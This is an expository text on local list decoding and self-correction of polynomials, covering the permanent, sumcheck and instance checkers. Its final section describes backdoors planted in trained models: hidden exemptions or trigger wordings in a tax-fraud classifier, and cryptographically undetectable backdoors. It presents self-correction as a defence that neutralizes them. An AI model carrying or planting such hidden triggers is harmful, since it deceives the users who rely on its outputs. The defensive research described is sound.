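The algorithm for prime fields avoids both problems because it needs only plain values at any set of points, so a corrector for the permanent modulo a large prime could use it in principle. But if the corrector can choose the field, it can already handle any fixed error rate below 100% by querying more points and using the Guruswami–Sudan algorithm. For agreement ρ and degree d along the curve, decoding up to the Johnson bound takes more than d/ρ² points on the curve, while decoding up to capacity would take only slightly more than d/ρ. With degree 20 and a solver that is right 1% of the time, these thresholds are 200,000 and 2,000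 points, before allowing for chance variation.

If the problem fixes the field, decoding up to capacity would also raise the tolerable error rate. For polynomials of degree 100 modulo 10,007, the degree along a random curve is up to 200, so the Johnson bound on the curve is about 86% and the capacity is 98%.

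## How does local list decoding turn a mostly wrong solver into a short list of programs?

List decoding along a random curve through x gives a list of possible values for P(x), where P is the correct polynomial. But a majority vote over many curves may not identify the right one.

The lists also don't show which values at different inputs belong to the same polynomial. Suppose the solver follows P on half the inputs and P + 1 on the other half. The list at every input then contains two values that differ by 1. For 100 inputs, there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to choose one value from each list, and only two of them come from a single polynomial. If a function has only yes-or-no values, a list that contains both answers gives no information.

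Arora and Sudan (1997), in *Improved low-degree testing and its applications*, distinguish two goals for a corrector at low agreement ρ. The weaker goal, which researchers could already achieve, is to produce on the order of 1/ρ values for each input, one of them right. The stronger goal, now called *local list decoding*, is to produce on the order of 1/ρ programs, one of which is right on every input. The decoder outputs a short list of programs that may query the solver. For every polynomial that agrees with the solver on at least a fraction ρ of inputs, some program on the list should compute that polynomial at every input with probability at least 3/4. The decoding is local because each program queries the solver on only a small part of the input space.

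### The reference point

Sudan, Trevisan and Vadhan (2001), in *Pseudorandom generators without the XOR Lemma*, connect the lists by sending every line through the same point. They draw a random input z, the *reference point*, and guess a value a for P(z). Each pair (z, a) defines a program that answers a query at x as follows:

1. Query the solver along the line z + t(x − z), which passes through z at t = 0 and through x at t = 1.
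2. List-decode the answers.
3. If exactly one polynomial on the list has the value a at t = 0, output its value at t = 1. Otherwise give up.

P has the same value at z on every line, so a correct guess lets the program recognize P's entry on each list.

For example, let P(u, v) = uv + 3 and Q(u, v) = u² + v modulo 11. Suppose the solver computes P on half the inputs and Q on the other half, and the list for each line includes both. Let z = (1, 4), where P is 7 and Q is 5. To answer at x = (2, 5), the program uses the line (1 + t, 4 + t), on which P becomes t² + 5t + 7 and Q becomes t² + 3t + 5. With the guess 7, it keeps the first polynomial and outputs its value at t = 1, which is P(2, 5) = 13 = 2 modulo 11. With the guess 5, it keeps the second and outputs Q(2, 5) = 9. The two guesses give one program for P and one for Q.

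The reference point (0, 3) would not work, because P and Q both equal 3 there. Both entries would match the guess on every line, so the program would always stop without an answer. P and Q agree at only 10 of the 121 inputs, so a random z avoids this problem about 92% of the time.

The decoder doesn't know P(z), but it can try every possible value. The version that Kumar and Ron-Zewi present outputs one program for each of the q elements of the field. Sudan and colleagues shorten the list by decoding the solver's answers along one more random line through z. This gives a list of polynomials that probably includes P's restriction to that line, so the decoder tries only the values those polynomials take at z.

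### Why the guess usually picks the right entry

Even with the right guess, the program can fail at x, either because P is missing from the list for the line or because another entry has the same value at z.

If x and z are both random, any two points on the line through them are independent, so Chebyshev's inequality applies and no curve is needed. For agreement ρ, the expected number of right answers on the line is ρq, and the variance is at most ρq. The probability that fewer than half the expected number are right is therefore at most 4/(ρq). A program that lists every polynomial matching at least a ρ/2 fraction of the answers will therefore rarely miss P.

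Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d of the q points on a line. This bounds the chance that they match at a random point, but z has a fixed position on the line, t = 0. Sudan and colleagues resolve this by reordering the random choices, since joining two random points x and z is equivalent to drawing a random line and then picking two random points on it. The list depends only on the line and the solver's answers there, so z is random relative to the list. Each wrong entry therefore matches P at z with probability at most d/q, and the chance that any of the ℓ entries is wrong but matches P at z is at most ℓd/q.

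The argument also covers entries that match the solver on one line but do not come from any polynomial on the whole input space.

Take a polynomial of degree 10 modulo 10,007, such as the permanent of a 10 × 10 matrix, and a solver that is right on 4.5% of inputs. On a random line it gives an average of 450 right answers. Suppose the program lists every polynomial that matches at least 360 answers, which the Guruswami–Sudan algorithm can do with multiplicity 4:

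- P is missing from the list with probability at most 5.2%, by Chebyshev's inequality.
- The list has at most 118 entries, by the count that leads to the Johnson bound.
- Each of the up to 117 wrong entries matches P at z with probability at most 0.1%, which adds up to 11.7%.

With the right guess, the program therefore fails on at most 17% of pairs (x, z). By Markov's inequality, at least half of all reference points give a program that is wrong on at most 34% of inputs, compared with 95.5% for the original solver.

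### A second pass

The program may still be wrong at the x the user cares about, and running it again with the same z won't help. But its error rate is well below one half, so the curve corrector can correct its errors by querying it instead of the original solver.

In the example, a curve with 200 points needs more than 110 correct values and gets at least 132 on average. The probability that it gets too few is at most about 9%. Each of the 200 values takes 10,007 queries to the solver, for a total of about two million. That is a lot of work for one value, but it is far less than querying all of the roughly 10⁴⁰⁰ possible 10 × 10 matrices modulo 10,007.

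Sudan and colleagues assume a larger field, which lets them bound each kind of failure by 1/64. As a result, at least half of all reference points give a program that is right on at least 15/16 of inputs. The line corrector of Gemmell and colleagues can correct the remaining errors, provided the field has at least 2(d + 1) elements.

The procedure is repeated with new reference points, because up to half of them may be bad. In the example, a single round produces a correct program for P with probability at least 44%. At most 42 polynomials can agree with the solver on 4.5% of inputs, and twenty rounds find all of them with probability above 99.9%. These rounds produce up to 2,360 programs, many of them duplicates or the products of wrong guesses. Sudan and colleagues shorten the list by estimating from random samples how often each program agrees with the solver and discarding those whose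 estimated agreement is below ρ/2.

### The theorem and its constants

The theorem of Sudan and colleagues says that for some constant c the method works whenever

ρ > c√(d/q).

The list has on the order of 1/ρ programs. Producing the list and answering a query with one of its programs each take time polynomial in the number of variables, d, log q and 1/ρ. In a very large field, the programs query a random sample of points on each line, so the time depends on log q and not on q.

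The paper does not optimize c but states that the method works for any c above √2 if d/q is small enough. The √2 comes from Sudan's decoder for polynomials in one variable, which needs about √(2dm) right values among m points. For d = 10 and q = 10,007, the threshold √(2d/q) is about 4.5%. Later papers quote the result with different constants. *A Fourier analytic approach to Reed Muller decoding* gives √(2d/q), while Goldreich and colleagues give 2√(d/q), or 6.3% here.

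One step of the proof as written requires much higher agreement: at least 4√(2d/q), or 18% in the example, and also at least 512d/q, or 51%. A unique corrector could handle a solver that is right 51% of the time. The second requirement falls faster as the field grows, and once q exceeds about 82,000, both are below 6.3% for degree 10. The calculation above reaches 4.5% in the smaller field because it uses the Guruswami–Sudan decoder, a sharper bound on the list's length, and a curve instead of a line in the second pass. The same calculation works at 4%, but it then guarantees only about one good reference point in five.

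Sudan and colleagues wanted to use the theorem for *derandomization*, which means replacing randomized algorithms with deterministic ones. Impagliazzo and Wigderson had proved in 1997 that if some problem solvable in exponential time requires circuits of exponential size, then every efficient randomized algorithm for a yes-or-no problem has an efficient deterministic counterpart. Their proof starts with a function that every small circuit gets wrong on at least one input, and makes it harder in three stages until small circuits do little better than guessing.

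Local list decoding shows that the first stage, which encodes the function as a polynomial in many variables, is enough except for a final conversion to yes-or-no values. If a small circuit computed the polynomial on even a small fraction of inputs, one of the programs on the list would turn it into a somewhat larger circuit that computes the original function everywhere. The proof only needs the right program to exist, so nobody has to find it.

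### Earlier algorithms

Goldreich and colleagues published the first algorithm for this problem in 1995. It outputs the coefficients of every polynomial that agrees with the solver often enough. For linear functions c₁x₁ + … + c_nx_n, it finds the coefficients one at a time, keeping a list of candidates for the first i coefficients. To test a candidate, it fixes the remaining variables at random values, which makes the rest of the function an unknown constant. It then varies the first i variables and subtracts the candidate's prediction from each of the solver's answers. It keeps the candidate if one value appears among the differences noticeably more often than chance would produce.

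To extend an entry by one coefficient, the algorithm queries the solver at two inputs that differ only in the next variable. If both answers are right, dividing their difference by the difference in that variable gives the coefficient, so the algorithm doesn't need to try all q values. The list stays short because only a few linear functions can agree that often with any one solver.

For degree d and n variables, the running time is (n/ρ) raised to a multiple of d, and the required agreement is on the order of √(d/q). Any algorithm that writes out coefficients must take time that grows exponentially in either d or n. A general polynomial of degree 10 in 100 variables (one for each entry of a 10 × 10 matrix) has about 47 trillion coefficients. Programs that compute values on request avoid this exponential growth. A user who wants the coefficients can recover them by interpolating from a program's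 values.

Arora and Sudan were the first to produce such a list in time polynomial in both n and d. Their algorithm came from a new analysis of the *low-degree test*, which checks whether a table of values is close to a low-degree polynomial. The test picks a random point on a random line and compares the table's value there with that of a polynomial in t that is supposed to describe the table on that line. Earlier analyses did not cover tables that pass less than half the time. Arora and Sudan proved that even a table with a low passing rate must agree with some low-degree polynomial on a substantial fraction of inputs, if the field is large enough. This result also lets a user estimate how often a mostly wrong solver is right, which had been an open problem.

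The proof is difficult and relies on results about when a polynomial in several variables stays irreducible after a substitution. The required agreement is some power of d divided by some power of q, with exponents not given in the paper. Sudan and colleagues need neither the test nor its analysis, and their threshold is lower. Their algorithm also replaces that of Goldreich and colleagues except for linear functions, where the older algorithm works for any agreement noticeably above 1/q. For q = 10,007, 1/q is 0.01%, while the newer algorithm's threshold of √(2/q) is 1.4%.

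If the input space is small enough to read in full, the first pass can be simpler. Grossman and Moshkovitz (2018), in *Amplification and Derandomization Without Slowdown*, give a combinatorial algorithm that produces on the order of 1/ρ functions. Every polynomial with agreement ρ matches one of them on all but a fraction ε of inputs, so a unique corrector can fix the remaining errors. The algorithm runs in nearly linear time in the size of the solver's table but needs ρ > ε + 2√(d/q) and ε > (2/q)^(1/3). In the example, these conditions require agreement of at least 12%.

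### Derivatives at the reference point

The Johnson bound for polynomials of degree d corresponds to an agreement of √(d/q), lower than the √(2d/q) of Sudan and colleagues. The difference is small for degree 10 modulo 10,007, where the two figures are 3.2% and 4.5%. It matters more at high degrees. If d is a quarter of q, the Johnson bound is 50%, while √(2d/q) is 71%, which is more than the 62.5% needed for unique decoding.

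Kumar and Ron-Zewi explain that the lists on lines get longer as the agreement approaches the Johnson bound, until the chance that some wrong entry matches P at z is no longer small. They address this by guessing P's derivatives at z as well as its value, which is a simpler version of a method from *Improved decoding of Folded Reed-Solomon and Multiplicity Codes* (2018). If two polynomials have the same value and the same first s − 1 derivatives at a point, their difference has a zero of multiplicity s there. A nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d/s such zeros, so the chance of a match falls from d/q to d/(sq).

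There are too many guesses to try them all. In 100 variables, a guess consists of 101 numbers (the value and first derivatives), so modulo 10,007 there are more guesses than inputs. The decoder therefore draws many lines through z and list-decodes each one. It keeps a guess only if, on at least half the lines, the guess is consistent with some entry on that line's list. For fixed d/q, the number of surviving guesses has a bound that does not depend on q. However, the number of lines grows exponentially with the number of variables, so this method suits polynomials in few variables.

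Kopparty's *List-Decoding Multiplicity Codes* (2015) uses random planes instead. Even when an adversary places the errors, a random plane through a fixed input contains close to the average share of them with high probability. Restricting the polynomial to a plane, unlike a curve, does not raise its degree, but the method needs about q² queries and a decoder for polynomials in two variables.

Kopparty's algorithm decodes multiplicity codes in several variables, where each answer includes partial derivatives, up to the Johnson bound. *Improved decoding of Folded Reed-Solomon and Multiplicity Codes* exceeds that bound with a method that tolerates error rates up to nearly the full distance when each answer includes enough derivatives. The improvement is possible because a polynomial's partial derivatives determine its derivatives along any line, so the decoder can use the stronger algorithms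 for multiplicity codes in one variable.

At the end, the program has to return P's partial derivatives at x, but the line through z gives only the derivatives in one direction. The decoder therefore draws more lines through x to get a short list of possibilities, and keeps the one consistent with the line through z.

### Why the list cannot be much shorter

If 1/ρ is a whole number K, a solver can have agreement ρ with each of the polynomials P, P + 1, …, P + K − 1. A local list decoder must provide a separate program for each, because any two of these polynomials differ at every input.

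Randomness barely shortens the list. If the decoder includes each of the K polynomials' programs with probability at least one half, the list contains at least K/2 programs on average. If it must include all of them almost every time, the average is close to K. A list on the order of 1/ρ programs is therefore the shortest possible up to a constant factor, regardless of the method or computing power.

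A solver that agrees with the correct polynomial P on 4.5% of inputs can agree just as often with 21 others, and the upper bound on the number of candidates at that level of agreement is 42. Identifying P among the 22 takes fewer than five bits of information, but the solver's answers don't contain them. The value of P at the reference point is enough to identify it, unless two of the polynomials agree there.

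## How can the right program be picked from the list?

When several polynomials fit the solver's answers equally well, the information that singles out P has to come from another source.

The user can estimate from a random sample how often each candidate agrees with the solver, then pick the one that agrees most. This rule works if the wrong answers are scattered, but in the worst case it guarantees nothing that a unique corrector does not. Suppose the solver matches the correct polynomial P on 20% of inputs and returns the values of another polynomial Q on the rest. The rule then picks Q. In general, a wrong polynomial can match all the wrong answers, plus the right answers on a d/q fraction of inputs. P is therefore sure to have the largest agreement only if ρ > 1 − ρ + d/q, that is, ρ > (1 + d/q)/2, which is the unique-decoding limit.

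The missing information is small, however: log₂ L bits, rounded up, name the right one of L candidates.

### Advice

Complexity theorists can sometimes assume that these bits are available, because a circuit handles inputs of only one length and a proof that a circuit exists may build any fixed bits into it. Trevisan and Vadhan, in *Pseudorandomness and Average-Case Complexity via Uniform Reductions*, point out that the local list decoder of Sudan and colleagues requires no other advice. The algorithm flips its coins, then receives the advice, and only then sees the input. The advice may depend on the coin flips, which determine the right program's position on the list, but the same advice must work for every input. In the earlier example, where twenty rounds of decoding produced 2,360 programs, 12 bits are enough.

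The coin flips can also be fixed in advance and built into the circuit. If the procedure fails on each n-bit input with probability below 2^(−n), then by the union bound, some sequence of coin flips works for all 2ⁿ inputs.

An ordinary algorithm has no source of advice, and Trevisan and Vadhan argue that every general method needs it. A method that treats both the function and the solver as black boxes amounts to a decoder for an error-correcting code. Without advice, it would have to return a single answer at error rates where several are possible. So a method without advice has to use some special property of the function or the solver.

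### Trusted answers

A *trusted answer* is a value of the function that the user knows to be right from another source, such as a slow but reliable calculation. Suppose the list has 20 candidates, all polynomials of degree 10 modulo 10,007. The user draws a random input after the list is complete, obtains the trusted answer there, and discards every candidate with a different value. Each of the 19 wrong candidates agrees with P on at most 10/10,007 of the inputs, so the probability that any of them survives is at most

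19 × 10/10,007 ≈ 1.9%.

A second trusted answer at another random input reduces this to about 0.002%.

The user can also avoid the risk by choosing an input on which all 20 candidates have different values. The candidates form 190 pairs, so at least 81% of inputs have this property. The user can find one by running the programs on random inputs, which requires no trusted answers. One trusted answer on that input then rules out every candidate except P.

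Testing the candidates on inputs whose correct answers are easy to compute may not identify the right program. For example, the permanent of a triangular matrix, whose entries below the diagonal are all zero, is the product of its diagonal entries. But the determinant of a triangular matrix is the same product. If the solver mixes permanents with determinants, we can't distinguish the two candidates by testing them on triangular matrices, however many we use.

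The user needs a trusted answer only once, so it can be worth a large calculation. Ryser's formula gives the permanent of a 40 × 40 matrix in roughly 40 × 2⁴⁰ steps, or 44 trillion. That is feasible once but slow to repeat for every query, and the program selected using the answer then works for all other 40 × 40 matrices. For 100 × 100 matrices, the formula would take about 10³² steps, so the trusted answer has to come from another source.

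When candidates agree on more inputs, each trusted answer rules out fewer of them. Two different parities agree on half of all inputs, so a trusted answer on a random input rules out a wrong parity with probability one half. For the 25 candidates possible at an error rate of 40%, the chance that a wrong one remains after twelve such answers is at most 0.6%. Polynomials of degree 10 on bit strings can agree on all but 1/1,024 of the inputs. With 20 such candidates, the user may need about 7,100 random trusted answers to reduce that risk to 1.9%.

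Choosing the inputs helps much more here. The user runs two of the remaining programs on random strings until their outputs differ, then asks for a trusted answer on that string. At least one of the two programs must be wrong there, so each trusted answer removes at least one candidate. 19 trusted answers are therefore always enough.

### Checkable answers

For some functions, the user can check any answer directly. Nareddy and Mishra give the *discrete logarithm* as an example in *New Techniques for Constructing Rare-Case Hard Functions* (2025). Given a prime p, a number g whose powers include every nonzero number modulo p, and a nonzero number l, the task is to find r with gʳ = l modulo p. No efficient classical algorithm is known for finding r, but the user can check a proposed r with one quick exponentiation.

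Suppose p = 11, g = 2 and l = 9. The corrector draws a random exponent, say 3, and queries the solver at 9 × 2³ = 72, which is 6 modulo 11. A correct solver returns 9, because 2⁹ = 512 is 6 modulo 11. Subtracting 3 gives r = 6, which passes the check because 2⁶ = 64 is 9 modulo 11. If the check fails, the corrector draws another exponent.

A corrector for the discrete logarithm can check each proposed answer by raising g to that power, so wrong answers only slow it down and it needs no list decoding. Multiplying the input by a random power of g makes every query uniformly random, so a solver that is right 1% of the time gives the answer after 100 queries on average. The proof of the Goldreich–Levin theorem uses a similar check, testing each candidate with the one-way function. No such check is known for a proposed value of the permanent.

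### Trusted answers from smaller matrices

Cai, Pavan and Sivakumar obtain the trusted answer for the permanent from a smaller instance of the same problem. The permanent of an n × n matrix X is a sum over the entries of its first row. Each entry is multiplied by the permanent of its *minor*, the matrix that remains after deleting the entry's row and column. Computing the permanents of all n minors this way would take about n! steps. With list decoding, one permanent of size n − 1 is enough. In outline:

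1. Draw a random curve D(t) of matrices that passes through the minors at t = 1, …, n.
2. Query the solver along the rest of the curve and list-decode the answers. One polynomial on the list should be the permanent of D(t).
3. Find a value t₀ at which all the polynomials on the list differ, and compute the permanent of D(t₀) by the same method.
4. Keep the polynomial that has this value at t₀. Its values at t = 1, …, n are the permanents of the minors, which give the permanent of X.

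Each level calls the next one only once, so the work doesn't multiply. The recursion ends at a 1 × 1 matrix, whose permanent is its only entry, and all the trusted answers are built up from that case.

Suppose a solver computes permanents modulo 10,007 and is right on 20% of matrices of every size smaller than 10 × 10. For a 10 × 10 matrix, a curve of degree 9 can pass through the ten minors, and making its other points pairwise independent raises the degree to 11. The permanent of a 9 × 9 matrix then has degree up to 99 along the curve. If the decoder lists every polynomial that matches at least 18% of the 9,997 answers, then by Chebyshev's inequality the list includes the right one with probability at least about 96%. The list has at most 7 entries, and each of the 21 pairs agrees at no more than 99 values of t. So for at least 79% of the possible values of t₀, all the entries have different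 values. Over nine levels the chances of failure add up to at most about 36%, which a majority vote over repeated runs can reduce.

Cai, Pavan and Sivakumar reach the 1/poly(n) threshold this way. They show that an efficient algorithm that is right on a 1/poly(n) fraction of n × n matrices can be turned into an efficient randomized algorithm for all of them. The original algorithm may also be randomized. The theorem also holds for integer matrices with entries from an interval of similar size.

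Feige and Lund had earlier ruled out much lower success rates under a stronger assumption. They use an *interactive proof*, in which an efficient verifier questions a prover with unlimited computing power and catches false answers by choosing the questions at random. A solver with a tiny success rate would make it possible to prove the value of a permanent in a constant number of rounds. Such a proof is weaker than an efficient algorithm, so the contradiction requires assuming that the polynomial hierarchy differs from AM, the class of problems with constant-round interactive proofs. In return, the prime p can be exponential in n, and the success rate they rule out shrinks as a power of 1/p.

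### Testing candidates with the sumcheck protocol

An interactive proof can also test the programs on a list, with each program acting as the prover. Nareddy and Mishra do this for functions they construct from NP-complete problems. A yes-instance of such a problem has at least one *certificate*, a string of bits that an efficient algorithm can verify, such as an assignment that makes a logical formula true. They turn the verification into a polynomial g by replacing "a and b" with ab and "not a" with 1 − a. The sum of g over all bit strings is then the number of valid certificates modulo p.

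For the formula "z₁ or z₂", the polynomial is

g(z₁, z₂) = 1 − (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂) = z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂,

and its values at the four pairs of bits add up to 3. Suppose a wrong program on the list returns 4, with arithmetic modulo 11. The *sumcheck protocol*, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan introduced, tests the total one variable at a time:

1. Ask the program for the sum over z₂ alone, with z₁ set to each possible value r, and interpolate a polynomial h(r) from the answers. The correct one is g(r, 0) + g(r, 1) = r + 1.
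2. Reject the program if h has too high a degree or if h(0) + h(1) differs from the total.
3. Fix z₁ at a random value r₁, take h(r₁) as the new total, and treat z₂ in the same way.
4. When every variable has a fixed value, compute g directly and compare.

To get past step 2, the program with total 4 must return a different line, such as 2r + 1. This line agrees with r + 1 only at r = 0, so for any other r₁ the new total is wrong too. The same reasoning applies to z₂. If the value is still wrong at the end, the user catches the error by comparing it with a value computed without the program. A wrong total passes with probability at most 2/11 modulo 11, and at most about 0.02% modulo 10,007. For k variables and degree d, the bound is dk/p. This bound depends on the degree check in step 2, since a polynomial of high degree could match the correct one for most values of r.

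The program has to supply these partial sums, but it computes only the full sum. Nareddy and Mishra solve this by adding variables a and b and replacing each zᵢ in g with aᵢzᵢ + bᵢ. Setting aᵢ = 0 and bᵢ = r fixes the i-th variable at r. The full sum then counts every term twice, so half of it is the partial sum. This turns every question in the protocol into a query to the same function at another input.

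The protocol interpolates h from its values at all p elements of the field, so p can only be polynomial in n, but the number of certificates can be exponential. The protocol therefore recovers the count modulo many different primes and combines the results with the Chinese remainder theorem, which determines a number from its remainders.

The method is efficient only in the formal sense. If certificates have length n^c and the solver is right on a 1/n^α fraction of inputs, the proof uses primes slightly above n^β, where β = 3 + 10⁶(α + c). For α = c = 1, these primes exceed n^2,000,000.

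### Instance checkers

Trevisan and Vadhan avoid the need for advice for a broader group of problems by using *instance checkers*, which Blum and Kannan introduced. An instance checker for a yes-or-no function f takes an input x and a program that may or may not compute f. It can query the program before returning yes, no or "fail". If the program is right everywhere, the checker always returns f(x). For any program, the checker returns the wrong yes-or-no answer with probability at most 1/4.

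The user runs the checker on x with each program in turn and stops at the first result other than "fail". If the user accepts a value only when seven independent runs of the checker all return it, a wrong program leads to a wrong value with probability at most 1/4⁷. For a list of 1,024 programs, the total chance of a wrong value is then at most 1/16. The right program passes all seven runs, so if it is on the list, the procedure returns f(x) with probability at least 15/16. The checker may query inputs of a different length from x, in which case the list has to contain programs for that length.

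Instance checkers exist for every problem that is complete for #P (in its yes-or-no form), for PSPACE (problems solvable with polynomial memory) or for EXP (problems solvable in exponential time). They come from interactive proofs for these classes. Each checker is specific to one known function, so its existence doesn't contradict the impossibility argument for black-box methods.

With this tool, Trevisan and Vadhan proved that if efficient randomized algorithms could solve every problem in EXP on slightly more than half of the inputs, they could solve all of them on every input. More precisely, suppose some problem in EXP takes more than t(n) time in the worst case. Then EXP contains a problem that no randomized algorithm running in time t′(n) can solve on more than a 1/2 + 1/t′(n) fraction of inputs, where t′ is a fixed power of t. The earlier method of Impagliazzo and Wigderson needs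 a much larger worst-case bound, about t(t(n)). For t(n) = 2^√n, that is far more than exponential time, so their method gives no result here.

### What each hardness result assumes

These selection methods turn a solver with a low success rate into an algorithm that is correct on every input. So if the corresponding worst-case problem is hard, each method implies that a function is hard on almost all inputs. In the table, BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that efficient randomized algorithms can solve, and P^#P is the class of those solvable in polynomial time using a #P solver.

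| Function | Success rate ruled out | Assumption | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent over a large enough field | 1/poly(n) | P^#P ≠ BPP | Cai, Pavan and Sivakumar |
| Permanent modulo p | A power of 1/p, up to factors polynomial in n | AM differs from the polynomial hierarchy | Feige and Lund |
| Certificate counts for any NP-complete problem | 1/n^α | NP is not contained in BPP | Nareddy and Mishra |
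| Certificate counts for satisfiability | 1/n^α | P^#P is not contained in BPP | Nareddy and Mishra |
| Some problem in EXP | 1/2 + 1/t′(n), in time t′(n) | Some problem in EXP takes more than t(n) time | Trevisan and Vadhan |

For Nareddy and Mishra's functions, α can be any positive number, but each α needs its own function. Their results also hold for circuits of polynomial size, if no such circuits solve all of NP or, for satisfiability, all of P^#P. The functions count certificates, which is probably harder than deciding whether one exists, so the results do not show that problems within NP are hard on average.

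Nareddy and Mishra also derived stronger bounds from the Randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that for some ε > 0, no randomized algorithm can solve 3-SAT (satisfiability for formulas whose clauses have three literals) with n variables in 2^(εn) time. If the hypothesis were true, computing their functions on even a 1/n^α share of inputs would take 2^(n^δ) time for some δ > 0. But in October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The randomized form of the hypothesis is also false, because every deterministic algorithm counts as a randomized one. The bound derived from it is therefore no longer supported, and neither is another that relied on the strong version of the hypothesis.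 None of the results in the table depends on either. The first bound could still be true, because its proof works under the weaker assumption that 3-SAT takes 2^(n^δ) time for some δ > 0.

The results for the permanent are about exact values in a finite field or over the integers. Aaronson and Arkhipov need a similar result for approximate permanents of complex Gaussian matrices to show that a simple kind of quantum computer is hard to simulate. That result was still an unproven conjecture when Bouland, Datta and colleagues worked on it in *Exponential improvements to the average-case hardness of BosonSampling* (2024).

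### The same two steps in statistics

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2017) applies list decoding and trusted answers to datasets in which most of the points are corrupt. Suppose the task is to estimate the mean of a distribution, but only 10% of the points come from it and the rest can be anything. An adversary can add nine shifted copies of the genuine points, so that ten different means fit the data equally well and no method can return a single reliable estimate.

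Their algorithm instead returns a list of estimates whose length is on the order of 1/α. If the distribution's standard deviation is at most σ in every direction, one of them is within about σ/√α of the true mean, up to logarithmic factors. They call this *list-decodable learning*.

A few verified points can then select an estimate from the list, a setting called *semi-verified learning*. A user can compare two estimates that are far apart by projecting the verified points onto the line through both and checking which estimate they lie closer to. Only the spread along that line matters, so the number of verified points needed does not grow with the number of dimensions. It grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. Unlike a trusted answer for a polynomial, a verified point is a noisy sample, so it can't separate estimates that are close together, but a user who wants an approximate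 mean doesn't need it to.

Later work improved the accuracy and extended the method to other problems. For Gaussian data, Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart showed in 2018 that the best possible error grows only as the square root of log(1/α), and gave algorithms that need more computation the closer they get to it. In 2019 Karmalkar, Klivans and Kothari, and independently Raghavendra and Yau, found algorithms for linear regression when most of the data is corrupt. Their problem is close to the polynomial one, since the goal is to find every linear function that fits a minority of the points. But unlike a statistician, who has to work with the data available, a self-corrector can choose its queries.

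### Abstaining or returning the whole list

Without outside information, a corrector can run every program on the list and return a value only if all the outputs agree. If the right program is on the list, this value is correct. Over a large field, though, the corrector would almost always abstain, because two different polynomials of degree 10 modulo 10,007 agree on at most 0.1% of inputs.

On bit strings, a user who abstains whenever the candidates disagree may rarely have to abstain. If each of 19 wrong candidates of degree 10 differs from P on only 1/1,024 of the inputs, all 20 programs agree on at least 98% of inputs. Telling such similar candidates apart takes many random trusted answers, but on most inputs the user doesn't need to know which one is right.

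The corrector can also return every candidate's value at x. A list of 20 values is useful if the user can test each one later, or if all 20 lead to the same decision.

For the permanent, even a short list is as hard to produce as the exact value. Suppose an efficient program returned, for every n × n matrix, a list of at most k values that included the permanent, with k polynomial in n. Picking a value from the list at random would give the permanent with probability at least 1/k. The method of Cai, Pavan and Sivakumar would turn this randomized solver into an efficient randomized algorithm for the permanent of every matrix.

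## Can self-correction neutralize errors planted in a trained model?

A self-corrector's guarantee holds wherever the errors are, so it also covers errors that someone planted. In machine learning, such errors are known as *backdoors*. A backdoored model works normally on almost all inputs but gives outputs the attacker chose on a few. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) uses self-correction to remove backdoors without finding them.

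Their example is a tax authority that buys a model to flag fraudulent returns. The model is right on 90% of returns, but the vendor has hidden in it a list of people whose returns always pass. Alternatively, the vendor could arrange for any return to pass after a small change to the address, such as writing "E 64th St." instead of "East 64th Street", and sell the right wording to tax evaders. Measuring accuracy on random returns reveals neither scheme.

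Inspecting the model may not reveal planted errors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, showed that an attacker can use cryptography to plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect. A corrector doesn't need to detect them, because it computes its answer from the model's outputs at random inputs, where the model is usually right. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

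### What counts as secure

Goldwasser and colleagues require a corrector's output to be essentially the same as that of a clean model, which depends on the true data but not on the suspect model. This must hold for every input, including one the attacker picks, and for every suspect model that is accurate enough. The corrector can't guarantee the right label for every input, because the true labels may be noisy. The clean model may still make mistakes, but the attacker can't choose which inputs it gets wrong.

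For numerical outputs, "essentially the same" means within a margin δ of the clean model's value, except with negligible probability. The attacker may still control where in this margin the output falls. The user can limit this by adding a random offset to the output and rounding down to a multiple of, say, 10δ. The attacker then has only about a 10% chance of affecting the result, but the guaranteed margin of error grows from δ to 11δ.

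The guarantee requires the suspect model to be accurate on average, which the user can test on random inputs with trusted labels. If the model gives no bad answers on 300 such inputs, the share of bad answers is below 1% with 95% confidence. The guarantee also requires the true labels to have a known structure, such as being close to a linear function, which the user generally has to assume. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this their only security assumption, since the attacker controls the model but not the true labels.

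Some assumption of this kind is necessary. If every input had an independent random label, the labels of other inputs would give no information about the label at x. Goldwasser and colleagues show that in this case, a corrector that can only query the model would have no real advantage over learning from clean samples.

### Linear labels

Suppose the inputs are uniformly distributed over a bounded convex region of n-dimensional space, and the labels are close to a linear function plus a constant. The two-call corrector for linear functions doesn't work here, because its query x + r, for a random point r, may lie outside the region. Even when x + r lies inside the region, its distribution depends on x, so an attacker who knows x can plant errors where the query is likely to fall.

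Goldwasser and colleagues instead draw two points on a line with x so that each is uniformly distributed over the region:

1. Draw a uniformly random point, and follow the ray from x through it to the edge of the region. Call the distance from x to the edge t.
2. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1, and take the point on the same ray at distance t·u^(1/n) from x.
3. Query the model at both points, and extend the straight line through the two answers back to x.
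4. Repeat with new points, discard pairs that are too close together, and return the median result.

The exponent 1/n spreads the points evenly through the ball. Drawing the second distance uniformly between 0 and t would put too many points near x, because the share of an n-dimensional ball's volume within distance r of its center grows as rⁿ. In 100 dimensions, half of the volume lies in the outermost 0.7% of the radius.

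As a result, both points are usually far from x and close to each other, which magnifies small errors. Suppose t = 1 and the points are at distances 0.99 and 0.98 from x. The value at x is 99 times the answer at the nearer point minus 98 times the answer at the farther one. If the answers are off by 0.001 in opposite directions, the result is off by 0.197. This problem doesn't arise in a finite field, where an answer is either right or wrong.

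The theorem for this method allows up to 1% of answers to be arbitrarily wrong. If the rest are within δ/(20n) of the true labels, where n is the number of variables, the corrected value is within δ of the linear function, so the error grows by a factor of 20n. With 100 variables, a corrected value within 1 unit requires those answers to be accurate to 0.0005. The number of queries doesn't depend on n, and the constants in the proof imply that about 10,000 are enough to keep the failure probability below one in a million.

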